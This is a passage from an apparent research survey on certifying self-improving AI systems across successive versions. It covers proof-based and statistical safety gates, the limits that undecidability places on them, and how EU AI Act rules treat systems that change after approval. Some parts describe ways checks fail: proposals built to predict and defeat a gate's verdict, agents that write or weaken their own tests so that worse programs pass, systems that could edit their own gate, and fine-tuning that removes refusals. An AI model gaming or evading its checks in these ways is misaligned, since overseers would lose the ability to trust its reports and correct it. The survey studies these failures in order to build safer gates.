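Now let the next version take a number $n$ and work out the old version's answers to $0, 1, \dots, n$. If any of them is 1, it outputs 2. Otherwise it outputs 0. Then

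$$\Phi(p_M) \text{ is safe} \iff M \text{ never halts}.$$

We can prove that every $p_M$ is safe today, but no algorithm can predict for every $M$ whether the next version will be safe, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. If $M$ halts after a billion steps, testing the new version with $n$ equal to a billion reveals the failure, but no number of passed tests rules out a failure at some larger $n$.

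### Proofs for a designed class

A certifier only needs to be right about the programs in one system's lineage, so Gumbau Mezquita's claim that only systems that have stopped evolving can receive lasting certification is too strong.

A system with a fixed output filter is a counterexample. Let 2 be the forbidden output again, and let each version consist of an inner program, a time limit and a filter. The filter passes on the inner program's answer if it is 0 or 1 and arrives in time, and otherwise outputs 0. The rules permit any change to the inner program and any finite time limit, but no change to the filter. Every version is then safe, and one short proof covers them all without predicting what the inner program will do. The behaviour never has to settle down, since version $k$ could output 1 for input $k$ and 0 for everything else.

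He accepts a similar point when he discusses containment. If the rules allow only a small, fixed set of changes, his theorem may not apply, though the system loses some capacity for self-improvement. How much it loses depends on the specification. A filter can easily check that a payment is below a limit, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises every misleading answer. For language models, this difficulty is probably a bigger obstacle than undecidability.

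Harrison and colleagues compare their result to a problem about programming languages. No algorithm can decide for every grammar whether it is unambiguous, meaning that each sentence has only one reading. But only unambiguous grammars pass a simple test called LR(*k*), and most programming languages have a grammar that passes it. Some unambiguous grammars fail the test, so language designers avoid those. Developers of AI systems could likewise restrict themselves to designs they can prove safe, though this would exclude some safe designs.

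*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) works through a small class of this kind. Each program combines $d$ true-or-false inputs in a tree whose nodes each apply AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one input is true). All nodes start as AND, and an agent repairs the program by changing the nodes it has permission to change. With eight inputs, an agent permitted to change only the four bottom nodes can reach $3^4 = 81$ programs, while one permitted to change all seven nodes can reach $3^7 = 2{,}187$.

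Suppose the target program outputs "true" when all the inputs in the first half are true, or all those in the second half are. The agent cannot build it while the top node has to remain AND. If the first half is all true and the second half all false, the target outputs "true". But AND, OR and XOR all output "false" when their inputs are all false, so the second half of the tree passes "false" to the top node, which then outputs "false". This holds for every program that could be built, whatever search method the agent uses. If the target were a forbidden behaviour, the argument would be a trajectory guarantee.

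In Lu's experiments, when the agent could change all seven nodes, using counterexamples from failed attempts to guide the search cut the average number of calls to the checker from 1,094 to about 10, but the agent could still reach only the same 2,187 programs. The checker compares a program with its target on every possible combination of input values, which takes 256 comparisons for 8 inputs and about 18 quintillion for 64. The proof about the top node is equally short in both cases.

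A proof that uses a program's structure also avoids a problem with testing. Gumbau Mezquita considers checks that examine finitely many inputs at each stage and approve any system that handles those inputs correctly. For every such check, he constructs a lineage in which every version passes but is unsafe, because each behaves well only on the inputs the check will examine. He extends this result to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that it can observe only finitely many outputs. But a verifier can also read the code, and the proof about the filter covers infinitely many inputs.

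The same point weakens his argument against using AI systems to supervise one another. He holds that a supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises, so any chain of supervisors has an unverified system at the top. However, a small, fixed program can check a proof about a far more capable system, and people can examine that program themselves instead of building another supervisor above it.

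### When a proposal depends on the verdict

A gate has a further problem if a proposed update can work out what the gate will decide. In the model of Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. The current program scores 0. The gate reads the current program and a proposed replacement, and always reaches a verdict. It should be *reliable*, accepting only improvements, and *non-conservative*, accepting every improvement. Now consider a proposal $q$ that works as follows:

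1. Run the gate on the current program and $q$.
2. If the gate accepts $q$, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects $q$, output 1.

The proposal $q$ scores 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate either accepts something that is not an improvement or rejects an improvement. No gate can therefore be both reliable and non-conservative. The proposal has to refer to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. Moser and colleagues also proved the theorem about gates in the proof checker Lean.

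The argument also works for safety, using a proposal that behaves safely if the gate rejects it and unsafely if the gate accepts it. But a safety guarantee only requires the gate to be reliable. A gate that rejects everything is reliable, and so is one that accepts only updates that come with a valid proof. With the score above, a gate that requires proofs misses infinitely many real improvements, because some programs score 0 by running forever and no sound proof system can prove this for every such program.

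Moser and colleagues examine several ways around the result:

- **Choosing from a list.** The gate could search a list of proposals for an improvement instead of judging each one. No procedure can always find an improvement when the list contains one and never return anything else, even if it can read the code that generates the list.
- **Tossing coins.** If a randomised gate always finishes and errs at most a third of the time, a computer can simulate every sequence of tosses and take the more likely verdict. The result would be a perfect gate without randomness, which cannot exist.
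- **Secrecy.** A proposer who can't see the gate's code can't write $q$ directly, but $q$ still exists, and every verdict helps the proposer predict the next one.
- **Asking a person.** The theorem covers only automatic gates, so it does not rule this out.

Limits on time and on the number of proposals restore both guarantees. Suppose the score counts only an output that arrives within $T$ steps, and the gate considers at most $B$ proposals, each generated within its own time limit. The gate can then run every proposal for $T$ steps and choose one that scores higher than the current program. The self-referential proposal no longer works, because it has to run the gate inside itself, which takes more than $T$ steps, so it cannot answer in time and scores 0. Apart from generating the proposals, the gate has to simulate about $T \times (B+1)$ steps.

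These guarantees apply only to the timed score. Moser and colleagues give an example in which every accepted update raises the timed score and lowers the true one. With ten tasks, the original program solves all of them, but too slowly to count. Each update speeds up one task and gives up on another:

| Accepted updates | Tasks solved in time | Tasks solved eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
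| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

None of these updates predicts or deceives the gate. An occasional evaluation with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. A safety test with a time limit has the same weakness, because it misses any harm a system does after the test ends.

### Finite systems and finite horizons

The deletion algorithm described earlier decides safety for any system with finitely many states and a computable list of changes, but the number of states doubles with every additional yes-or-no setting.

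Checking only a fixed number of changes ahead can take less computation. If at most 10 changes are possible at each point, there are at most about 1.1 million sequences of up to 6 changes, but 1.1 trillion of up to 12. If the states are programs, each safety check needs a time limit as well. The developer has to repeat the analysis before the system has made the number of changes it covers.

Both methods need a bound on the whole system. If the system is finite only because someone has fixed the number of agents, the result may not hold for more agents. In general, a property can't be checked for all finite sizes at once. Gumbau Mezquita cites Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every logical formula whether it holds in all finite structures. But there is a method that works for any number of identical copies.

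### Any number of identical copies

If every copy has the same finite set of possible states, and it doesn't matter which copy is in which state, we can describe the whole population by counting the copies in each state. A *vector addition system* consists of such counters and the permitted changes to them. Each change adds a fixed integer to each counter, and it can happen only if no counter would fall below zero.

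Suppose agents share a database and need a permit to write to it. The counters record the number of waiting agents, writing agents and free permits. The system starts at $(1, 0, 1)$, with one waiting agent and one permit, and allows three changes:

- *Copy*: one waiting agent becomes two.
- *Start*: a waiting agent takes a free permit and begins to write.
- *Finish*: a writing agent returns its permit and waits.

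There is no limit on the number of copies, so listing every state would never end. The safety question is whether two agents can ever write at once. This is a *coverability* question, because it depends on whether the system can reach a state with at least $(0, 2, 0)$ on its counters.

An algorithm can decide whether two agents could ever write at once by working backward from $(0, 2, 0)$ to find the smallest states that could lead there. It needs only the smallest ones because extra agents or permits never prevent a change. The search always ends, since in any infinite sequence of such states, some later state is at least as large as an earlier one on every counter. The smallest dangerous states are $(0, 2, 0)$, $(0, 1, 1)$ and $(1, 0, 2)$. In each, the total number of writing agents and free permits is 2. That total starts at 1 and no change alters it, so two agents never write at once,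 however many copies there are.

If a writing agent could also copy itself along with its permit, $(0, 1, 0)$ would be dangerous too. The system can reach that state in one change, so the guarantee would fail.

Larger systems can be extremely costly to check. Pilipczuk, Schmitz and Sinclair-Banks (2025), in *A Note on the Parameterised Complexity of Coverability in Vector Addition Systems*, review the known bounds. With $d$ counters and an input of size $n$, the best algorithms take time

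$$n^{2^{O(d)}}.$$

Ignoring constants, the exponent is 8 for three counters and 1,024 for ten. The time is so long because the shortest route to a dangerous state can be that long, a result Richard Lipton proved in 1976. *Coverability in VASS Revisited* (2023) closed the remaining gap between the known upper and lower bounds on that route's length. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic problems, no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

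Deciding whether a system can reach an exact number is harder still. For example, the whole population can shut down only if the number of running agents can reach exactly zero. For exact targets in general, the computation needed in the worst case grows like the Ackermann function, which eventually outgrows $2^n$, $2^{2^n}$ and every taller tower of exponents of fixed height.

The way copies communicate also affects the cost. In 1992 German and Sistla, in *Reasoning about Systems with Many Processes*, gave automatic methods for any number of identical processes that communicate in pairs. Guillou, Sangnier and Sznajder, in *Wait-Only Broadcast Protocols Are Easier to Verify*, compare this with broadcasts, which reach every process at once:

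| Communication between copies | Cost of checking whether any copy can reach a bad state |
|---|---|
| In pairs, all copies identical | Polynomial time |
| In pairs, with one separate controller | Double-exponential time with German and Sistla's method |
| By broadcast, if no copy can both send and receive in the same state | PSPACE-complete |
| By broadcast, without that restriction | Grows like the Ackermann function |

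A broadcast can move every copy in one state to another state at once. Ordinary vector addition systems can't represent this, because each step changes the counts by fixed amounts, while the number of copies a broadcast moves depends on how many are in the starting state. Shared memory can have the same effect on a population of AI agents, since one new entry may change what all of them do next.

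German and Sistla also show that some requirements on several copies remain decidable, such as the rule that two processes never write at the same time. But when the system has a controller, no algorithm can check every requirement written in a logic that refers to several individual processes.

These methods suit simple software better than agents that learn, because copies with different memories are in different states. If each agent's memory held just 20 yes-or-no facts, the system would need about a million counters, one for each combination. A developer can instead group agents only by their externally enforced permissions, count each group, and assume, as with the imaginary helper described earlier, that an agent might do anything its permissions allow. The resulting proof covers any number of copies with any memories.

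## Bounding total risk over many changes

When no proof covers what a language model does, a gate has to rely on tests, and tests sometimes pass a bad change. No gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else. Developers can still try to limit the probability that a bad change ever gets through.

### How small errors add up

As calculated earlier, a 1% chance of accepting a bad change at each step grows to about 63% over 100 independent changes. Branching makes this worse. Suppose each new descendant has an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe and passing the gate. In a line of ten descendants, the chance of at least one such error is $1 - 0.999^{10}$, or about 1%. If every system instead has two successors for ten generations, there are $2 + 4 + \dots + 1{,}024 = 2{,}046$ descendants, and the chance is $1 - 0.999^{2046}$, or about 87%.

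Errors may also be linked. If all 2,046 happened together or not at all, the chance of any error would be only 0.1%, but an error would make the whole population unsafe at once. The expected number of unsafe descendants is about two whether the errors are linked or independent.

### Dividing a fixed allowance

However the errors are linked, the chance of at least one is never more than the sum of their individual chances. A developer can therefore fix a total $\delta$, such as 5%, and give each change an allowance so that the allowances add up to at most $\delta$. In a line with no planned end, the $k$-th change can have

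$$\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right).$$

The first $n$ allowances add up to $\delta\,(1 - \tfrac{1}{n+1})$, which stays below $\delta$ however long the line becomes.

In the doubling tree, allowances have to shrink faster than the generations grow. Generation $g$ has $2^g$ members. If each gets $\delta/4^g$, the whole generation uses $\delta/2^g$, and all generations together use $\delta$. With $\delta = 5\%$:

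| Generation | Members | Allowance per member | Allowance for the generation | Test tasks per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.25% | 2.5% | 880 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.31% | 1.25% | 1,150 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0049% | 0.16% | 1,990 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.0000048% | 0.0049% | 3,370 |

The last column assumes that testers run the old and new versions on the same random tasks, score each from 0 to 1, and observe an average gain of 10 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, implies that they need about $200\ln(1/\alpha)$ tasks to establish a real gain at allowance $\alpha$. A member of generation 10 needs only about four times as many tasks as a member of generation 1, although its allowance is 262,144 times smaller. Total testing still grows exponentially because the number of members grows exponentially.

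The scheme also requires a limit on how fast the tree grows. With three successors per system, the same allowances add up to $3\delta$, and with four their sum is infinite. Developers can avoid needing this limit by having each parent divide its remaining allowance among its successors, as with the budgets described earlier.

Allowances can also cover a choice among several candidates. In *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a program proposes a batch of edited copies in each round and keeps at most one. If the allowances for all rounds add up to at most $\alpha$, the chance of even one wrong verdict across all rounds is at most $\alpha$. The method saves work by comparing every candidate with the same parent scores and stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient. In six recorded runs in which a Qwen model rewrote its own system prompt, the method used 19.4%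 of the possible scores on average and made no wrong decisions.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite increases its expected utility. Nobody can produce such proofs for large systems that learn from noisy data. In *SGM* (2025), Wu, Yin and colleagues propose the Statistical Gödel Machine, which replaces the proof with a statistical test. They have since revised the paper heavily.

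The test works like a series of bets on the candidate. It runs the current system and the candidate on the same tasks and records each difference in score as a number $X_i$ between $-1$ and $1$, where positive numbers favour the candidate. The certificate is the product

$$E_n = (1 + \lambda X_1)(1 + \lambda X_2)\cdots(1 + \lambda X_n),$$

with a stake $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The gate accepts the $k$-th candidate if $E_n$ reaches $1/\alpha_k$, where $\alpha_k$ is that test's allowance. If the candidate is no better than the current system, no bet raises the product on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha_k$ to $\alpha_k$, even if testers look at the result after every task. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a total of 5% and the allowances for a line given above, a candidate that wins every task passes after 21 tasks if it is the first to be tested, and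 after 43 if it is the tenth.

The main theorem covers the whole run. Suppose that, given everything that happened before test $k$, the chance of accepting a candidate that is no improvement is at most $\alpha_k$. Then

$$\Pr(\text{any false acceptance}) \le \sum_k \alpha_k \le \delta.$$

The tests don't have to be independent, and candidates may depend on earlier results. If the objective also stays fixed and the operators install exactly the version they tested, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ no accepted change makes the system worse at that objective.

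The method in the original paper carried the product over from one candidate to the next, so strong evidence for a good change could have let a later bad one pass the threshold. In the revision, the product restarts at 1 for every test. The revision also changes the reported gain in image recognition from 5.5 percentage points to 1.5, because the larger figure came from a different baseline comparison.

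The new experiments give mixed evidence for the gate's value. In one, programs for numerical integration changed their settings over many rounds. A gate that used only a quick screening test accepted a harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted no harmful changes, but it needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. A simpler gate, which allowed a 5% error on each test with no limit on the total, also accepted none and needed fewer evaluations.

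In a second simulation, with 40 rounds per run, the Statistical Gödel Machine falsely accepted a change in at most 0.2% of runs, compared with 3.4% to 4.0% for the simpler gate. Nearly all the false acceptances it avoided were of changes with no effect. When only small gains were available, it accepted about 0.3 improvements per run, while the simpler gate accepted 1.3.

Wu and colleagues also trained a real image classifier with a limit of two tests. The gate accepted the first candidate, which was about 12 points more accurate, and rejected the second, whose gain of 0.4 points on development data disappeared in the test. This shows that the procedure can run, but two tests provide almost no evidence about long lineages.

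The guarantee no longer holds if someone chooses a candidate after seeing its test results, if the test data are contaminated, if the evaluator changes, or if operators reset the allowance when it runs low. Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem covers only an average, like the guarantee by Cai and colleagues described earlier. The scores would also have to measure safety to support a safety claim, for example by recording whether the system refuses harmful requests.

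### Limiting the proportion of bad changes

A developer might accept a few bad changes in return for more good ones. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, propose a gate that limits the expected proportion of accepted changes that cause an unacceptable loss. They tested it on agents that rewrote their own prompts, memory and workflows for 30 rounds, using two language models and three benchmarks. On average, 2.8% of the changes it accepted brought no real improvement, compared with 45.6% for a gate that accepted any change that raised the validation score. Two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three changes between them in all the runs.

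Final performance differed much less, because later improvements made up for earlier losses. Averaged over the six settings, agents with the new gate gained 24.8 points and agents with the permissive gate gained 23.6. But later improvements cannot undo the harm from a change that leaks private data or launches a dangerous successor. A limit on the proportion of bad changes is therefore a poor basis for a safety guarantee, since a 5% limit permits 50 bad changes among 1,000 accepted ones.

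The method also tolerates a small loss at each step, up to 10 points in the main experiments. It compares each candidate only with the latest version, so it would allow three successive losses of 9 points, which add up to 27. Comparing each candidate with the original system as well would catch this.

### Bounded risk with unlimited improvement

A fixed total allowance $\delta$ may eventually stop improvement. If each test has at most $N$ win-or-loss results, even the best candidate is at most $2^N$ times as likely to pass as one that is exactly as good as the current system. A candidate that is exactly as good passes test $k$ with probability at most $\alpha_k$, and these limits sum to at most $\delta$, so the expected number of accepted changes is at most $2^N\delta$. Wu and colleagues conclude that such a system will, with probability 1, accept only finitely many changes. The bound is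 far too large to predict when the system will stop changing.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks when a gate can avoid this. Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts the $n$-th proposed change if it is unsafe, and $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens's *dual conditions* are

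$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty, \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \mathrm{TPR}_n = \infty.$$

The first bounds total false acceptance, and the second requires that accepted improvements continue without limit.

A finite sum is a weak safety requirement. If every proposal is unsafe and errors are independent, the chance of never accepting one is

$$\prod_{n=1}^{\infty}(1-\delta_n) \le e^{-\sum \delta_n}.$$

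This chance is positive when the sum is finite and every $\delta_n$ is below 1, but it can be tiny. With a sum of 5, it is at most 0.7%. Scrivens at one point calls a system that meets the condition "almost surely safe", but that term requires a probability of 1. A 95% guarantee for any pattern of errors requires a sum of at most 0.05.

The impossibility theorem concerns *classifier* gates, which compute some features of a proposed change and accept it if those features look safe. No such gate can meet both conditions if:

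- safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that any range of features that sometimes occurs in safe changes also sometimes occurs in unsafe ones, and no features favour safety too strongly;
- the two distributions of features stay the same over time;
- $\delta_n$ falls at least as fast as $c/n^p$ for some constants $c$ and $p > 1$.

The proof uses an inequality of the form $\mathrm{TPR}_n \le K\delta_n^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ is below 1 but close enough to 1 that $p\beta > 1$. The true positive rates are then at most a constant times $1/n^{p\beta}$, so their sum is finite.

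Suppose the gate measures one feature, which follows a bell curve for safe changes and another bell curve, one standard deviation lower, for unsafe ones. The best possible gate then has these rates:

| Unsafe changes accepted | Safe changes accepted |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.33% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0087% |

At the strictest setting, a gate that judged a million safe proposals would accept about 87 of them.

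The third condition is essential. Scrivens acknowledges that the theorem does not cover schedules that shrink more slowly, such as $\delta_n = 1/(n \ln^2 n)$, whose sum is still finite. In the bell-curve example, the best gate with this schedule meets both conditions. The ratio $\mathrm{TPR}_n/\delta_n$ grows faster than any power of $\ln n$, so $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ eventually exceeds $1/n$, whose sum is infinite. Improvement would continue forever, but extremely slowly.

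The gate can also reduce the overlap by running more tests on later proposals. Detecting a gain of fixed size takes only moderately more tests as the allowance shrinks, as the table for the doubling tree showed. Extra tests don't help if the gains keep shrinking too, or if no available test can detect the danger.

### A ball of safe versions

Scrivens's proposed escape is to prove a region safe. Start with a system whose parameters are $\theta_0$ and which someone has verified as safe with a margin $m$, such as a robot that always stays at least $m$ away from obstacles. Let $L$ limit how fast the robot's path can change as its parameters change. The gate accepts a new version $\theta$ if

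$$\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert < \frac{m}{L}.$$

The path then moves by less than $m$, so the robot still avoids every obstacle. This guarantee requires a correct margin, a value of $L$ that holds throughout the ball, and a fixed list of situations in which the robot will operate.

The ball is consistent with the impossibility theorem. Like a classifier, it judges a change by a simple feature, distance from $\theta_0$, but there are no unsafe versions close to $\theta_0$, so the theorem's overlap condition fails. The ball avoids the theorem's limit because we know where a safe region lies, and a classifier that used the same distance and boundary would do just as well.

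*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested 18 classifiers on changes to a small neural network that steers a simulated robot. Each classifier either kept accepting unsafe changes or rejected almost every change. All 500 changes checked against the ball were accepted, and none was unsafe. But those changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers judged. Fewer than one in a million changes of the size given to the classifiers would have fallen inside the ball.

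A system confined to one ball can accept changes forever without improving much, so when it nears the edge, Scrivens runs a full safety check on the new version and draws another ball around it. In tests with a simulated arm among obstacles, this worked without error in four of five runs, but in the fifth the gate accepted 6 unsafe versions in 400 checks. $L$ was estimated, so the guarantee depended on that estimate.

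A larger test covered 200 steps of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B. When the safety check used ten adversarial prompts, the model passed all 42 full checks. In another run, with 50 prompts, it failed 20 of 49 and ended below the required standard. A check that simply counts the prompts a model handles safely has another problem, because the count changes in jumps and no finite $L$ can limit how fast it changes.

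### Agents that write their own tests

The guarantees so far assume that the system under test doesn't control the tests. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when it does. In each of ten rounds, a language model rewrote both a program for playing an Atari game and the tests for that program. The researchers measured the program's real performance in games that the model never saw.

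Seven models each wrote programs to play five games. In all 35 combinations, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, yet 15 of these programs played worse than random. GPT-5.5's Pong program got a perfect score on the model's own tests but lost by 21 points, the maximum. Some models never found a good strategy, while others found one but later overwrote it, and their tests didn't detect that the program had got worse.

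Forbidding the models to weaken their tests did not reliably help. The researchers then added an outside audit called SEAL, which compares each new program with the current one in hidden games. The model receives only the decision to accept or reject the change. After a clear decline, SEAL restores the old program and tests. On the game Breakout, SEAL raised the average final score for all six models tested, in one case from 7.9 to 30.0. When the researchers showed the models the audit scores, the final result was worse for five models and the same for the sixth.

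Part of the benefit came from being able to keep the old version. In a smaller comparison with equal numbers of proposals, the average score was 7.7 without a gate, 13.9 with a gate that used the model's own tests, and 15.4 with SEAL. The audit also once wrongly accepted a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while real performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

There is a general limit on gates that use only evidence the agent can see or produce. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the distributions of that evidence for acceptable changes and for harmful ones. Guo and colleagues show that

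$$\Pr(\text{false rejection}) + \Pr(\text{false acceptance}) \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-),$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If it is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 80%, so one of them is at least 40%. A more careful reading of the same evidence cannot improve on this limit.

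This is one reason to put the gate outside the system it judges, where it can collect evidence that the system did not select. Another reason, given earlier, is that a system that can edit its own gate can remove the protection. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* likewise calls for standards that people can test independently of the rule under revision.

An outside gate still needs evidence that separates safe changes from harmful ones. *DoppelVet* (2026) studies pairs of updates that look identical to an agent's built-in checker but have different effects on safety. In a loop of ten generations, the share of runs that deteriorated at some point fell from 30.4% to 0.4% when a comparative check preceded each update.

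### Errors with a common cause

A gate outside the system may still make the same mistakes as the system. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that when one process writes both the code and its tests, the tests inherit that process's assumptions. It also cites evidence that language models recognise their own output and rate it more favourably than people do. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of bad changes. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of bad changes pass all three, but if the checkers are copies of one model and miss the same changes, 10% pass. A proof checker, or a tool that feeds a program odd inputs until it crashes, applies a different standard and is less likely to miss the same changes as the model.

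Allowances cover bad luck in the tests but not a fault in what the tests measure. If there is a 10% chance that the evaluator for an entire lineage overlooks some kind of harm, a 5% allowance gives a bound on total risk of 15%. Testing on more tasks with the same evaluator can reduce the 5% but not the 10%.

Reusing test tasks is another common cause of error. Wu and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds even when earlier results influenced the candidates, as long as the tasks are freshly drawn at random from a fixed pool. But the guarantee covers only average performance on that pool, so a lineage can keep improving on those tasks without improving anywhere else. Gao and colleagues require stronger evidence when the gate has already used the tasks. In one setting, 23% of accepted changes brought no improvement, and a large enough correction reduced that share to zero. Gao and colleagues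 have no method for determining the right correction from data.

### When the tasks change

People may use a system for a different mix of tasks than the one it was tested on, and a difference too small to matter for average performance can invalidate a guarantee about rare harm. Suppose the total variation distance between the two mixes is 0.01, meaning that the share of any set of tasks differs by at most one percentage point. An agent certified to do harm on at most 0.01% of tasks in the test mix could then do harm on up to 1.01% of tasks in use, about a hundred times the certified rate.

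A self-improving agent can cause the shift in its own tasks. If a coding agent becomes better at security work, its users may send it more of that work. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, notes that most guarantees in learning theory assume tasks and evaluators that the learner does not influence. When that assumption fails, the conclusion may still be true, but the theorem no longer supports it. Earlier work shows that repeated retraining can stabilize if each update shifts the tasks only slightly. Sengupta therefore keeps updates small and requires stronger evidence to allow for the shift, but leaves open whether the original guarantees still hold when the agent's updates change its tasks.

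Robots have to try out some changes in the real world, where testing can itself cause harm. A limit on false acceptance does not cover that harm, so developers need a separate limit for it. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) adds that wear on a robot's hardware can invalidate the assumptions behind later tests.

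## How laws and laboratories certify systems that change

Regulators and AI companies already have to decide which later versions of a system an approval covers. Most examine one version and specify which events call for another examination. A few approve certain changes in advance, which comes closer to a trajectory guarantee.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to complete a conformity assessment. This checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, accuracy and human oversight. A system that undergoes a *substantial modification* legally counts as new and needs another assessment.

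CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a policy analysis from a series with support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, explains when a change is substantial. The change must not have been foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, and it must either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. A provider can therefore extend an approval by planning ahead. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the passage of the Act that explains this rule, a system may keep learning after its release without becoming a new system if the provider determined the changes beforehand and the assessment covered them.

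The provider in effect submits a list of permitted transformations along with the system. Nobody has to prove that these changes are safe in every order, or however often they occur. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, and that providers can choose how broad the first assessment is. A broad assessment saves work later but needs evidence about more states of the system.

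In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to judge employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the system on the latest twelve months of applications, which could change how accurate it is for different demographic groups. It might also lower the cut-off for the shortlist, or the vendor might replace the underlying language model. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes count as substantial.

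Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, providers reassessing a changed product need not repeat tests on aspects that the change leaves unaffected. This works well for a machine with separate parts, but it is hard to know which aspects of a language model are unaffected, as Betley and colleagues' experiments with insecure code showed.

The rule also considers one system at a time. CERRE describes a hospital where System A estimates each patient's surgical risk and System C monitors patients on the ward for deterioration, with less sensitive alarms for those A rates as low-risk. A's provider recalibrates it on newer data, as planned, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. This update is probably not a substantial modification. But C now receives scores unlike those in its tests, so it may perform worse even though it has not changed. C's guarantee depended on an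 assumption about A that A's approval did not require anyone to maintain.

These rules do not bind providers yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It left the definition of a substantial modification unchanged. Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same type, so a provider can sell any number of copies of an old design.

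The regulation also makes it easier to trace a system's descent. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original provider must give it technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

### General-purpose models in Europe

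Providers can release a general-purpose model, such as the model behind a chatbot, without approval from any European authority, but they have continuing duties. The heaviest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, which the EU AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must keep assessing and reducing the large-scale risks their models pose.

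The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does after the main pre-training run starts, including distillation and merging, as part of the life of one model. The provider's duties therefore extend across the model's lineage, at least within one company, although no one certifies that the lineage is safe. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

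Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Its *General FAQ* describes modifications above this threshold as exceptional.

Compute is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety. For a model of fixed size, training compute grows roughly in proportion to the amount of training data. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text), so another company would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. Yet Cao and colleagues removed most of that model's refusals with only 200 steps of training on harmless data. Averaging the weights of two existing models takes no training, so a merge would apparently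 never reach the threshold.

The Commission set the threshold because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This suggests that the original provider should anticipate smaller ones. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also suggests this, because it requires safeguards that withstand attacks by fine-tuning. The code is a voluntary way for providers to show compliance, and its safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

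Providers that sign the code commit to a full risk assessment before release and to lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, such as after a period of time, after an amount of training compute or when the model gains access to new tools. Each provider must also report the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold. This report is a useful addition to a snapshot certificate because others can see which changes would invalidate the certificate.

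Providers must also report how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how they plan to develop it further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. These duties give regulators information about successor systems but do not limit their development.

The code also lets providers reuse some evidence from one model for another. If a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model, its provider need not give outside evaluators free access to it for monitoring after release. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the provider may also skip independent evaluation, and the comparison relies on benchmark results and features such as architecture. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* also lists an exemption from publishing summaries of safety reports.

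This exemption depends on whether the benchmarks would detect a relevant difference. A comparison of architecture and general ability could easily have rated Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models as equally safe, even though some no longer refused harmful requests.

The guidelines only partly cover internal use. They count a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights. A coding agent that helps build the next commercial model might qualify, but the Commission's examples do not make this clear.

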